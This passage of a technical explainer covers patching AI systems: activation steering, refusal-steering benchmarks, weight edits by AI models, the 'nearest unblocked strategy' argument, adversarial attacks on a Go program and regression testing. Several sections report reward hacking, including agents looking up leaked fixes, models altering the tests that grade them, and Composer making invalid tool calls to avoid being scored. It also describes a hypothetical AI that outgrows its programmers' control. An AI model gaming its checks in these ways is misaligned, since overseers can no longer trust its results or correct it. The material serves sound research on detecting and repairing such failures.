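Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how often steering one behaviour changes others. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and scored the output on 67. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. A typical side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, while steering in random directions changed it by about 0.007. Much of the pattern was a single trade-off, in which steering made the model either more elaborate or more terse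 in many ways at once.

Engineers often look for side effects by checking whether two directions are similar, but similarity explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects, unlike similarity, can depend on which of the two directions is steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. A direction's similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict its effect on refusals. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a direction changes as it passes through later layers. Without any steering, their forecast correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 percent of the cases it flagged.

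Engineers can also set a limit on the damage in advance. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose the strongest steering that kept the estimated loss on three general-ability tests within a fixed number of percentage points, then checked the choice on new questions. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5 percent of the chosen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7 percent did, and raising the limit to 5 points added little.

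Part of the failure at 1 point is probably due to the small size of the tests. Raj required even the pessimistic end of the estimate to stay within the limit. If steering changes the outcome on one question in ten, with as many gains as losses, the uncertainty on 1,500 questions is more than 1 point, so a harmless setting can fail. Passing doesn't show that a setting is harmless either, because some settings that preserved performance on the three tests still damaged abilities the tests didn't cover.

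### Testing the neighbours of a repaired prompt

A common use of steering is to make a model refuse a harmful request that it had answered. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, collected 400 such failures, 50 from each of eight models, and checked by hand that each model really had given usable harmful help. For every failure, a language model then wrote 29 neighbouring prompts:

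- 19 harmful variants, which keep the intent but change the wording, language, punctuation or spelling.
- 5 harmless prompts with the same structure.
- 5 harmless prompts that reuse the key harmful words.

If the original asked for help picking the lock on someone else's door, a prompt with the same structure might ask for help painting the door, and one with the same words might ask how locksmiths learn to pick locks. Both are benign neighbours. The harmful-neighbour correction score is the percentage of harmful prompts, including the original, that the model refuses. The benign-neighbour preservation score is the percentage of the ten harmless prompts that it does not refuse.

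Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods. AST adds a refusal direction to every prompt, while CAST adds it only when the model's signals match a certain pattern. AdaSteer varies the direction's strength with how harmful the prompt seems, and AlphaSteer learns how much to steer under a constraint meant to protect harmless prompts. The table shows results for three of the methods on two models, along with scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

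| Model and method | Harmful neighbours refused | Benign neighbours not refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unsteered | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.28 |
| Llama 8B, AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.09 |
| Llama 8B, CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.21 |
| Llama 8B, AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.78 |
| Qwen 3B, unsteered | 40.1 | 98.6 | 66.49 |
| Qwen 3B, AST | 95.6 | 66.8 | 45.68 |
| Qwen 3B, CAST | 82.5 | 82.4 | 63.05 |
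| Qwen 3B, AlphaSteer | 92.5 | 94.2 | 61.61 |

On Llama 8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but the share of benign neighbours the model would answer fell by 26.3 points. CAST steers only when a prompt matches its pattern, and exam questions on history or chemistry probably rarely do. A team that relied on MMLU would have released this patch believing it had no side effects.

AlphaSteer did much better on Qwen 3B. It raised refusals of harmful neighbours from 40.1 to 92.5 percent and lost only 4.4 points on benign ones. Yet the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88 points, so good results on neighbouring prompts did not rule out a loss in general performance. On Llama 8B, the same method lost 23.3 points on benign neighbours, mostly on prompts that shared the harmful prompt's structure but not its words. Good results on one model are therefore weak evidence of how the method will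 perform on another.

The benign score also somewhat overstates performance, because it counts only refusals as failures. A model that answers the question about locksmiths badly still gets full credit.

### AI models that edit weights by hand

In late 2026 researchers began to test whether language models could repair a network by reading its weights and writing new ones. Nusrat and Nusrat gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of their small radiotherapy-screening networks and the clinical protocol in words. The model had no data and could not run code. Each network had to send a request to a physicist if the request broke any of four rules, and to automated planning otherwise.

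Of the 18 networks with a planted flaw, the model correctly diagnosed and repaired 16. In three networks, the threshold for one rule was off by 3 gray of radiation dose, and the model corrected it by changing only one to three of the constants that determine when a unit switches on. Of the 16 repairs, 14 broke no correct decisions among about 420,000 test requests. The other two broke 2 and 18 decisions, in each case by sending a request to a physicist unnecessarily.

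Small edits based on a wrong diagnosis did more harm. In one network, the planted flaw was a hidden trigger, but the model wrongly identified a working rule as the flaw. Its edit changed a single parameter, left the trigger in place and broke 1,181 correct decisions, all on requests that a physicist should have seen. In another case, the model reported a fault in a healthy network and broke 2,018 decisions by changing two parameters. In both cases, the model ran out of time and marked its answers as unfinished, so engineers could have known not to trust them. Random edits matching the model's in number and size left some networks with only 46 percent accuracy.

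Some correct repairs also failed when the researchers ran the networks in 16-bit arithmetic, a faster format that typically can't hold numbers above about 65,000. The model had written weights of 100,000 or more into two of the repaired networks. In 16-bit arithmetic, the score became undefined for every request, and both networks sent all requests to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. A third repair, with weights of 50,000, failed on about a fifth of requests. All three repairs would have passed a test in the original format.

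Fine-tuning repaired more of the networks, though it changed nearly everything in them:

| Repair | Flawed networks repaired | Parameters changed, of 433 | Correct decisions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits by the language model | 16 of 18 | 1 to 53 (median 3) | 0 in 14 repairs, 2 and 18 in the others |
| Fine-tuning, constant learning rate | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | 0 to 2,538 (median 32) |
| Fine-tuning, original training schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | 0 to 114 (median 3) |

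With the original training schedule, fine-tuning took about three seconds and typically broke three decisions out of more than 400,000. It had the advantage of training on 200,000 correctly labelled requests, including the cases each network got wrong. For engineers who have such data, a hand-made edit adds little accuracy, but a physicist can read the repair line by line, and the rest of the network stays exactly as the hospital approved it.

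All these networks had a single planted flaw, so a correct edit raised the score at once. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo et al., 2026) tested AI agents on a harder case, in which several faults mask each other. It used 42 public networks with up to 230 million parameters, each with two or three planted bugs. Undoing any one bug recovers less than 20 percent of the lost performance. In one digit classifier, six units respond to mirror images of their usual patterns, and the next layer reads those units in the wrong order. Correcting the order doesn't help while the units still detect the wrong patterns.

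Each agent had 25 minutes and could run the network 50 times. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80 percent of the lost performance on average. Most of the 19 models recovered between 10 and 38 percent, although 13 of them found a bug in at least two thirds of their attempts. The most common failure was to make a correct edit and then undo it. In 85 percent of these cases, the edit had produced no gain when the agent undid it.

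Many engineers keep only the changes that raise the score, which is usually sensible but fails when a second fault hides the benefit of the first repair. On a text classifier with two bugs, Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both found and corrected the first, but the score didn't change. Fable undid its edit, while Astra kept its own because the repaired layers now looked like the healthy ones. Astra then found the second bug and restored the network.

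Faro and colleagues designed their bugs to mask each other, so the benchmark doesn't show how often this happens in practice. An agent can also keep too many edits. If it keeps every edit that brings no gain, it will fill the network with useless changes. Astra and the second-best model, GPT-6.2 Sol, kept about half of such edits, and most other models kept a quarter to a third. The OpenAI models also more often compared the network before and after an edit on the same inputs, which makes a small improvement easier to distinguish from chance. More time also helped Gemini 4 Neon, which recovered 25 percent of the lost performance on nine of the problems in 25 minutes and 83 percent in two hours.

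## Banning or penalising behaviour in a system that searches for high scores

Some systems choose what to do by search. They generate many candidate plans, score each one and carry out the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning searches more slowly, looking for high-reward policies during training. If engineers forbid one plan, the system switches to the highest-scoring plan that remains, which may be nearly the same and just as harmful.

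The plant controller doesn't search, and its second choice under a ban was little better than a guess. When a ban rules out the first choice of a system that searches, the system turns to another plan with a high score. If the score is wrong, that plan probably has the same fault as the first.

Suppose the plant's owners replace the controller with a planner that compares thousands of daily schedules and picks the one with the highest output. The score leaves out wear, and any load above 100 percent damages the turbine. The planner chooses a schedule at 120 percent. The engineers ban loads above 110 percent, so it chooses 110 percent. They lower the limit to 100 percent, and it chooses a schedule that runs at 100 percent and skips the daily maintenance stop. Each ban prevents the loads it prohibits, but the planner still picks schedules that cause extra wear because wear doesn't lower their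 score.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

This problem is usually called "nearest unblocked strategy", after an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The entry describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness, defined by the state of people's brains. At first the AI tells jokes and helps with chores. As it becomes more capable, it can consider more plans, and it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it switches to cocaine. Further penalties lead it to invent a drug that is on no list, then build a separate machine to administer heroin, then pay people to administer it, and then plan an advertising campaign for heroin.

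After the last of these patches, the AI goes back to helping with chores and the problem seems solved. But then the AI becomes more capable still, and new plans become possible. By then the programmers can no longer change it against its will, and it considers altering people's brains directly.

The argument depends on three preconditions:

- **Search:** The system looks for whatever best achieves its goal, so a similar plan with the same result can replace a blocked one. Stronger optimisation finds more of these substitutes.
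- **A wide space of plans:** People can't list all the close substitutes for a banned plan. They can in tic-tac-toe, where a ban on the centre square is safe because it is easy to check that no other square does the same job.
- **An incomplete goal:** The score omits much of what people value. A chess program doesn't need endless patches to define good play, because the rules state exactly what counts as winning.

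Arbital also gives the example of businesses that respond to a new law by adopting whatever practice barely complies with its wording. The entry recommends limiting an advanced AI to kinds of plan that people have approved, instead of letting it use any plan they haven't banned. The drawback is that the AI can't use a good plan that nobody thought to approve.

In the comments, one critic largely accepted the argument but doubted that anyone would build a system that maximises a score minus ad hoc penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". The reply was that other designs would probably also search a wide space for a maximum. Developers now train coding agents on imperfect scores with added penalties, though these agents have much narrower goals than the AI in the story.

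### How stronger search weakens a patch

Suppose 1 percent of the plans a system generates are harmful, and every harmful plan outscores every harmless one. A patch cuts the harmful share to 0.1 percent. If the system generates one plan and carries it out, the risk of harm falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

If the system generates n plans and picks the best, it will pick a harmful plan whenever there is at least one among the n. Let q be the harmful share. One plan is harmless with probability 1 − q, so n independent plans are all harmless with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The risk of a harmful choice is therefore

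risk = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Harmful share, q | 1 candidate | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (before the patch) | 1% | 63% | 99.996% | Over 99.999% |
| 0.1% (after the patch) | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

With 1,000 candidates, the patch reduces the risk only from 99.996 percent to 63 percent. If the system later compares 10,000 candidates, the risk returns almost exactly to its level before the patch. To reduce the risk to 1 percent with 1,000 candidates, the engineers would have to remove 99.9 percent of the harmful plans.

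A test on plans drawn at random would miss this. The engineers would find about one harmful plan in 1,000, down from ten, and correctly conclude that the patch had removed 90 percent of them. But the system carries out the highest-scoring plan it finds, so they need to test the plans it selects, with as much search as it will use after release.

The formula assumes that the harmful share is fixed and that the candidates are independent. If many candidates are near-copies, the system is comparing fewer distinct plans and the risk is lower. If the search builds on its best candidates so far, it may reach harmful plans much sooner than random sampling would.

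The result depends most on the assumption that harmful plans score higher than harmless ones. If the two kinds scored the same, the chosen plan would be harmful only 0.1 percent of the time after the patch, however many candidates the system compared. Correcting the score, where possible, would therefore help much more than banning another 90 percent of the harmful plans.

### Learning what the patches have in common

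Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that a system could treat its patches as examples and work out what they have in common. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, then a red one, and each accident leads to another patch. The common rule is presumably that the robot shouldn't break vases. Even the first patch requires some generalisation, because it has to cover white vases in every room and every light.

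Armstrong hoped the idea would extend much further, so that a system given patches against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether any set of patches is rich enough for this, and whether the system would learn to manipulate people instead.

One commenter thought neural networks might manage it, because training tends to find a simple pattern that fits the data, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the simple pattern can be the wrong one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is simpler than "do what people want" and fits the data equally well. Armstrong's proposal should therefore work when the intended lesson is also the easiest to learn from the patches.

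The lesson a model learns from patches also depends on its other training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on documents describing different principles, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. Kutasov and colleagues, who had reduced blackmail with examples that explained the assistant's choice, also trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories of AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

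The examples also have to cover the right kinds of failure. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained detectors on one kind of exploit and tested them on others. Detectors transferred fairly well between flattery and needlessly long answers, scoring 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They transferred poorly to or from gaming code tests, scoring 0.55 to 0.62. A detector trained on all three kinds did nearly as well on each as one trained specifically for it.

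Penalising exploits on one task can greatly reduce them on similar tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) penalised a language model whenever an exploit was detected during training. The exploit rate fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on one set of programming problems outside the training tasks, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another.

Other researchers apply the same idea to the score itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that starts with a hand-written reward function and learns a correction from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The method then retrains the system and repeats. This should replace the slow process of having an expert notice each flaw and rewrite the function.

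Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how well repeated correction works for language models. In each round, they collected preferences between the model's latest answers, trained a reward model to predict those preferences, and trained the language model to score highly on it. They used a much larger model in place of human judges, so they could see when the learned score rose without a real improvement. The gap between the learned score and the larger model's judgement tended to shrink from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and a small gap remained after the fourth.

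Keeping the preference data from all earlier rounds worked far better than using only the latest. Restarting each round of training from the original language model was reliable, whereas models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early exploitation of the reward, so correcting a reward doesn't necessarily undo what a model learned from the faulty one.

### Attacks on a Go program

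The board game Go offers a well-measured test of repeated patching. The searching system is an attacker that looks for ways to beat a Go program, and each patch to the program removes some of the attacker's winning plans. Researchers can then retrain the attacker and count how often it wins.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained adversary programs that learned only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This adversary won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, but human amateurs could beat it.

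The researchers added an override rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The patched program won 46 percent of its games against the unpatched one, so the rule weakened it only slightly.

They then trained a new adversary against the patched program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7 percent of games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. The adversary also won 97.3 percent of games against KataGo without the rule, so the rule hadn't created the weakness. A human expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90 percent of games.

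The passing rule probably held because a pass is a single, exactly defined move. Rings come in many shapes and sizes, and nobody had a rule that covered them all. From December 2022, KataGo's developers instead started a small share of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the program beat the old adversary in 94.1 percent of games without looking ahead, according to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring attack to win 47 percent of games against the same network, even when that network looked ahead with 4,096 visits per move.

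Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own training on attack positions, which they tested at two stages. The second alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the vulnerability. The table gives the attackers' win rates, with KataGo's visits in brackets.

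| Defence | Earlier attacks, after the defence | Attacks trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 0% | 91% (512), 65% (4,096) |
| Adding positions from those two new attacks, May 2024 | 0% (512), 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

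Every defence worked against existing attacks but failed when an attacker could search for new ones. The attacker that won 75 percent of games used only 9 percent as much computing power in training as the network it beat. The defences still made attacks harder. Another attacker, trained separately against the nine-round defender, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

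Nearly all the successful attacks still used rings. Tseng and colleagues note that people find the differences between these attacks subtle, and that an amateur can easily defend against all of them. KataGo had trained on many examples but generalised from them less broadly than a person would, much like a robot that has learned to spare only vases of certain colours.

The one exception, the 91 percent attack in the first row, probably exploits a weakness that existed before the defensive training rather than one the training caused. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Nobody had seen the attack before the defensive training, but KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudged such positions.

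The nine-round defence weakened the network in ordinary play. The original, undefended network won 66 percent of games against the final defender, with both at 4,096 visits. During the defensive training, 18 percent of games were against an attacker, which left fewer for normal play. The researchers had also switched off several features of KataGo's usual training for simplicity, so the attack games may not explain the whole decline.

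A later design, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), did better against the original ring attack. It combined the two types of network and cut the attack's success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. The paper leaves other adversarial strategies to future work, so this result should be compared with the table's results for the earlier attacks, against which the other defences also did well.

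### When a corrected reward leads to a new exploit

Developers of coding agents now repair rewards regularly, and the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives the clearest published account of what happened next. Its agent trained on real software bugs and could sometimes look up the published fix instead of solving the problem. The developers blocked the known way of doing this, but later in training the agent found others. They couldn't cut off the network, because agents need it to install software and read documentation, so they blocked a broader class of commands. When they inspected the agent's work by hand, they found that this had "effectively eliminated" the behaviour.

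The software company Cursor trains its Composer model on real users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two flaws in the model's reward. Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward again.

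In both exploits, the model avoided a low score by not producing a result that counted, though Jackson and colleagues don't say that the first correction led to the second exploit. Engineers who find one gap of this kind should look for other ways the model could avoid being scored.

Leaked answers can affect a large share of what an agent learns. In an early training run described in *Maco-RL* (2026), agents used them in 12.33 percent of all attempts on one set of tasks, but in 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers removed the leaks they had found. On another task, lenient grading by a language model had contributed to repeated collapses in reward, and they replaced it with stricter checks. Training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270, which is a good sign but doesn't show that no exploits remained.

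*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using an agent to look for exploits before the model could learn them. The agent checked the known routes to leaked solutions and searched for new ones, and it found many that the usual clean-up had missed. The developers repaired the environments and repeated the search until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any of them. The Go results suggest repeating this whenever the model being trained becomes better at searching.

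A penalty can also work if engineers can measure the behaviour exactly and score it below every alternative. While training the gift attacker, Tseng and colleagues found that it was dragging out 59 percent of games to the move limit. They scored such games as a loss, worth −1, and the share fell to 22 percent. But an ordinary heavy loss could score as low as −1.35, so stalling could still be the better option. When they lowered the score for stalling to −1.6, the stalling stopped completely.

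How much reward a model gets from solving problems legitimately can affect whether it looks for a new exploit. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models on programming problems and let them alter the tests that graded them. The models' first attempts to cheat this way failed, and after about ten training steps both turned to solving the problems. They could solve few of the harder ones, and from about step 25 they returned to altering the tests, now with a method that worked. Both models showed this pattern in all five repetitions.

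On easier problems, the more capable model kept solving them honestly, while the other still returned to the exploit. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to the exploit. The first exploit in this experiment failed by itself, without a patch, but the result suggests that a ban is more likely to hold if the system can earn a good score without the banned behaviour.

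Removing examples of an exploit from the training data may work even better than penalising it. In *Countdown-Code*, penalties reduced exploitation while the model's real performance kept improving. But removing all examples of exploits from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning kept exploitation near zero throughout.

A repaired grader also needs to be tested. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined programming tasks whose tests accepted wrong solutions. A language model wrote extra tests, and a second model judged whether they blocked the known exploit. The researchers then ran the new tests on a correct solution, which should pass, and on the exploit, which should fail. In 61 cases, the judge had approved a test and the run gave a conclusive result. The judge was wrong in 30 of them. Only one of the seven tasks it reported as repaired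 had actually been repaired.

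## Testing a patch for regressions

To test a patch, engineers have to compare the old and new systems case by case, because an overall score can rise while the most important cases get worse. A regression, also called a negative flip, is a case that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong. The reverse is a positive flip.

Suppose the plant controller makes one decision an hour for 10,000 hours and misses no real faults before the ban on shutdowns at high demand. The ban then has these effects:

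| | Right after the ban | Wrong after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 9,960 | 6 |
| Wrong before | 24 | 10 |

The patch raises accuracy from 99.66 to 99.84 percent by cutting errors from 34 to 16. All 24 positive flips are needless shutdowns that the system now avoids, but all six negative flips are real faults that it now misses. Accuracy depends only on the difference between the numbers of positive and negative flips, so a patch with 18 fixes and no regressions would have raised it by the same amount.

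Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers. They compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Each classified 78.3 percent of the test photographs correctly, but they differed on 10.4 percent. If the differences are equally common in both directions, replacing one network with the other breaks 5.2 percent of cases without improving overall accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one broke about 3 percent of cases.

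Updates to language models can also raise average accuracy while making performance on some questions worse. Cacioli (2026, *Beyond the Mean*) tested successive versions of two models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but the newer model did reliably worse on 10.3 percent of the questions and reliably better on 11.0 percent. It improved in economics, law and psychology but declined in physics. Qwen 3 did worse than Qwen 2.5 in law and better in physics, though the number of worsened questions was no higher than shuffling the two versions' labels could produce.

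Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted regressions on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The old models solved between 43 and 125 of them, and each new version failed 10 to 17 problems that its predecessor had solved. On these problems, the old model's confidence was hardly better than chance at identifying the regressions, so engineers could not rely on testing only the cases where the old model was unsure.

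These rates come from whole new versions, so a narrow patch may well cause fewer flips. They also aren't directly comparable, because Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old model got right, while Yan and colleagues divide by all cases. If the old model solved 50 of 164 problems and the new one flips ten of those, the rate is 20 percent by Sheng and Lu's definition and 6 percent by Yan and colleagues'.

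### What belongs in the test set

A useful test set for a patch has six parts, because each detects a different fault:

| Part | Example in the plant | What errors here reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Original failure | The needless shutdown that operators reported | The patch doesn't work |
| Variants | Other healthy hours at high demand, with different sensor readings | The patch is too narrow |
| Benign neighbours | A planned stop for cleaning during a busy hour | The patch is too broad and causes a nuisance |
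| Required action | Real faults at high demand | The patch blocks something the system must do |
| Earlier fixed failures | The overheating incident that led to the coolant rule | The patch has undone another repair |
| Ordinary use | Hours drawn at random from the records | The patch has side effects far from the failure |

Each part of a regression test needs its own pass mark, because a patch can do well on one part and badly on another. Canesse and colleagues, for example, found that a steering patch hardly changed a model's general knowledge score, but the model began refusing many harmless prompts similar to those the patch targeted.

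Tests built from complaints usually leave out cases where the action that drew the complaints is required. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) shows how to include them when the patch is meant to stop a language model from giving in to users. In one group of questions, the model first answers correctly and the user objects without new information, so the model should keep its answer. In the other, the model first answers wrongly and the user supplies relevant evidence, so it should change its answer. A model that never changes its answer passes every question in the first group and fails every question in the second.

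A test for a previously fixed failure should fail when the old fault returns and pass otherwise. If it also fails after harmless changes, engineers will learn to ignore it. In the benchmark for *Chronicle*, a tool that replays recorded agent runs, the tests for all six incidents failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code and after harmless changes.

The sample of ordinary use also helps show why a patch caused new errors. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) changes facts in a language model, then counts new errors among facts one to five links away. It also tests the model on 50 unrelated questions. If the model answers those as well as before, the errors have spread from the changed fact; otherwise, the update has damaged the model in general.

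Engineers can rerun many of these cases with small changes to the input, because an update can leave an answer correct but make it easier for such changes to overturn. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls this kind of regression a robustness negative flip.

Grouping closely related cases within each part, such as all bearing faults at high demand, helps because one failed case may be due to chance, while a score for the whole set can hide that the system now fails every case of one kind. *CASPER* (2026), a method for testing systems built on language models, tracks regressions by such groups, as earlier researchers did.

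### McNemar's test

Ni and colleagues counted the tasks that their patches to a spreadsheet agent's instructions fixed and broke. McNemar's test shows whether the split between the two is likely to be chance. If a patch makes no difference to performance overall, a task whose result changes is as likely to go from fail to pass as from pass to fail, like a coin toss. Tasks with unchanged results provide no evidence either way. With b tasks broken and c fixed, the statistic, as given in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), is

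(b − c)² / (b + c)

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time.

| Change | Fixed | Broken | Statistic | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step for the spreadsheet agent | 57 | 21 | 36² / 78 = 16.6 | 0.00005 |
| Another step | 26 | 46 | 20² / 72 = 5.6 | 0.02 |
| The shutdown ban | 24 | 6 | 18² / 30 = 10.8 | 0.001 |

The first patch almost certainly helped. The second probably did harm, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Ni and colleagues gave these two steps as examples from a sequence of ten. With ten harmless patches, the chance that at least one crosses the 5 percent threshold by luck is about 40 percent. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.5 percent here. The first step still easily meets this stricter threshold, but the second does not meet it.

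The third row shows that a patch can pass McNemar's test and still do far more harm than good. The test counts every flip equally, so the ban looks like a clear success. If the engineers weight each flip by the severity of its consequences, they can see that the ban does heavy net harm. Some repair methods build in such priorities, including DISTRREP, which You et al. describe as taking each error's risk level into account when it combines its corrections.

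Even with failures weighted by severity, enough small gains can outweigh a catastrophic failure, so for the most serious cases the engineers may prefer a fixed limit that applies regardless of gains elsewhere.

The formula is unreliable when few results change. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses exact coin-toss probabilities instead when fewer than 25 results change. Suppose a patch breaks five tasks and fixes none. If breaking and fixing a task were equally likely, the probability of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6 percent, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. That does not justify releasing the patch, and the five broken tasks are still worth examining.

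### Flips that the patch didn't cause

Some tasks that succeed before a patch and fail after it would have done so without the patch. If an agent completes a task with probability p, the chance that it succeeds in one run and fails in the next is p × (1 − p). For a task it completes 70 percent of the time, that chance is 21 percent.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software tasks. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation remained at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next word. Even the strongest model they tested both succeeded and failed on about 27 percent of tasks when given five attempts at each.

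Small details of the set-up can also change results. Many open models come with a template that inserts today's date into the prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only this date for six models on four benchmarks. Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 flipped a median of 6.6 percent of test items between right and wrong, though the score typically moved by only 2.3 points. Moving the date by one day flipped 4.3 percent. An engineer who tests the old system on Monday and the patched one on Tuesday may therefore blame the patch for flips caused by the change of date. None of the eleven evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues checked fixes the date by default.

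Repeated runs gave identical results when the date and everything else were fixed. Fixing the date keeps the comparison clean, but users will run the system on many dates, so engineers should repeat the comparison on several.

Chance flips inflate both counts in McNemar's test but don't invalidate it, because they are equally likely in both directions.

Chance changes from failure to success and from success to failure don't balance out if engineers select cases because they failed. Suppose an agent completes certain tasks half the time, and users report the runs that went wrong. If the engineers retry those tasks with a patch that does nothing, about half will succeed, and the patch will seem to have fixed them. To avoid this, the engineers should compare the patched system with new runs of the old system on the reported cases, not with the recorded failures.

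Repeated runs make real changes easier to detect. For one pair of models, Cacioli compared ten runs per question with the usual single run at temperature 0. The single runs missed 42 percent of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and 25 percent of the changes they did show were within normal variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that two models that each solve about half the problems in HumanEval must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if their error margins are calculated separately. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

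Repeated runs of a task should not be counted as separate tasks. Suppose a patch fixes 30 tasks and breaks 42. The test statistic is 2.0, which could easily be due to chance. If three runs produce the same flips and the engineers add them up, they get 90 fixed and 126 broken. The statistic rises to 6.0, which looks like strong evidence of harm even though they have tested no new tasks. They should average the runs for each task, then compare the averages. Wang explains that averaging removes the randomness in a model's answers but not the uncertainty from having chosen these questions instead of others.

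Closely related tasks cause the same problem. Suppose the 72 tasks that flipped in the second step were 36 pairs of near-copies that always flip together. There would be 13 independent fixes and 23 independent regressions, and the statistic would fall from 5.6 to 2.8, below the threshold. Variants of a single failure are related in this way, so 20 of them provide much less evidence than 20 separate failures. Cacioli credits Miller (2024) with introducing error margins for language-model tests that account for such clusters.

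Testing an agent for regressions can be expensive. Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a 10-point drop in success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 10 percent risk of missing the drop. A suite of 50 scenarios would then need 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. If engineers already know the old success rate exactly, 100 runs is about right for detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent, but a fall from 60 to 50 percent would take about 210.

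Bhardwaj recommends adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail, and stopping each test as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Early stopping reduced the number of runs by 78 percent in the paper's experiments.

### Showing that a required action still happens

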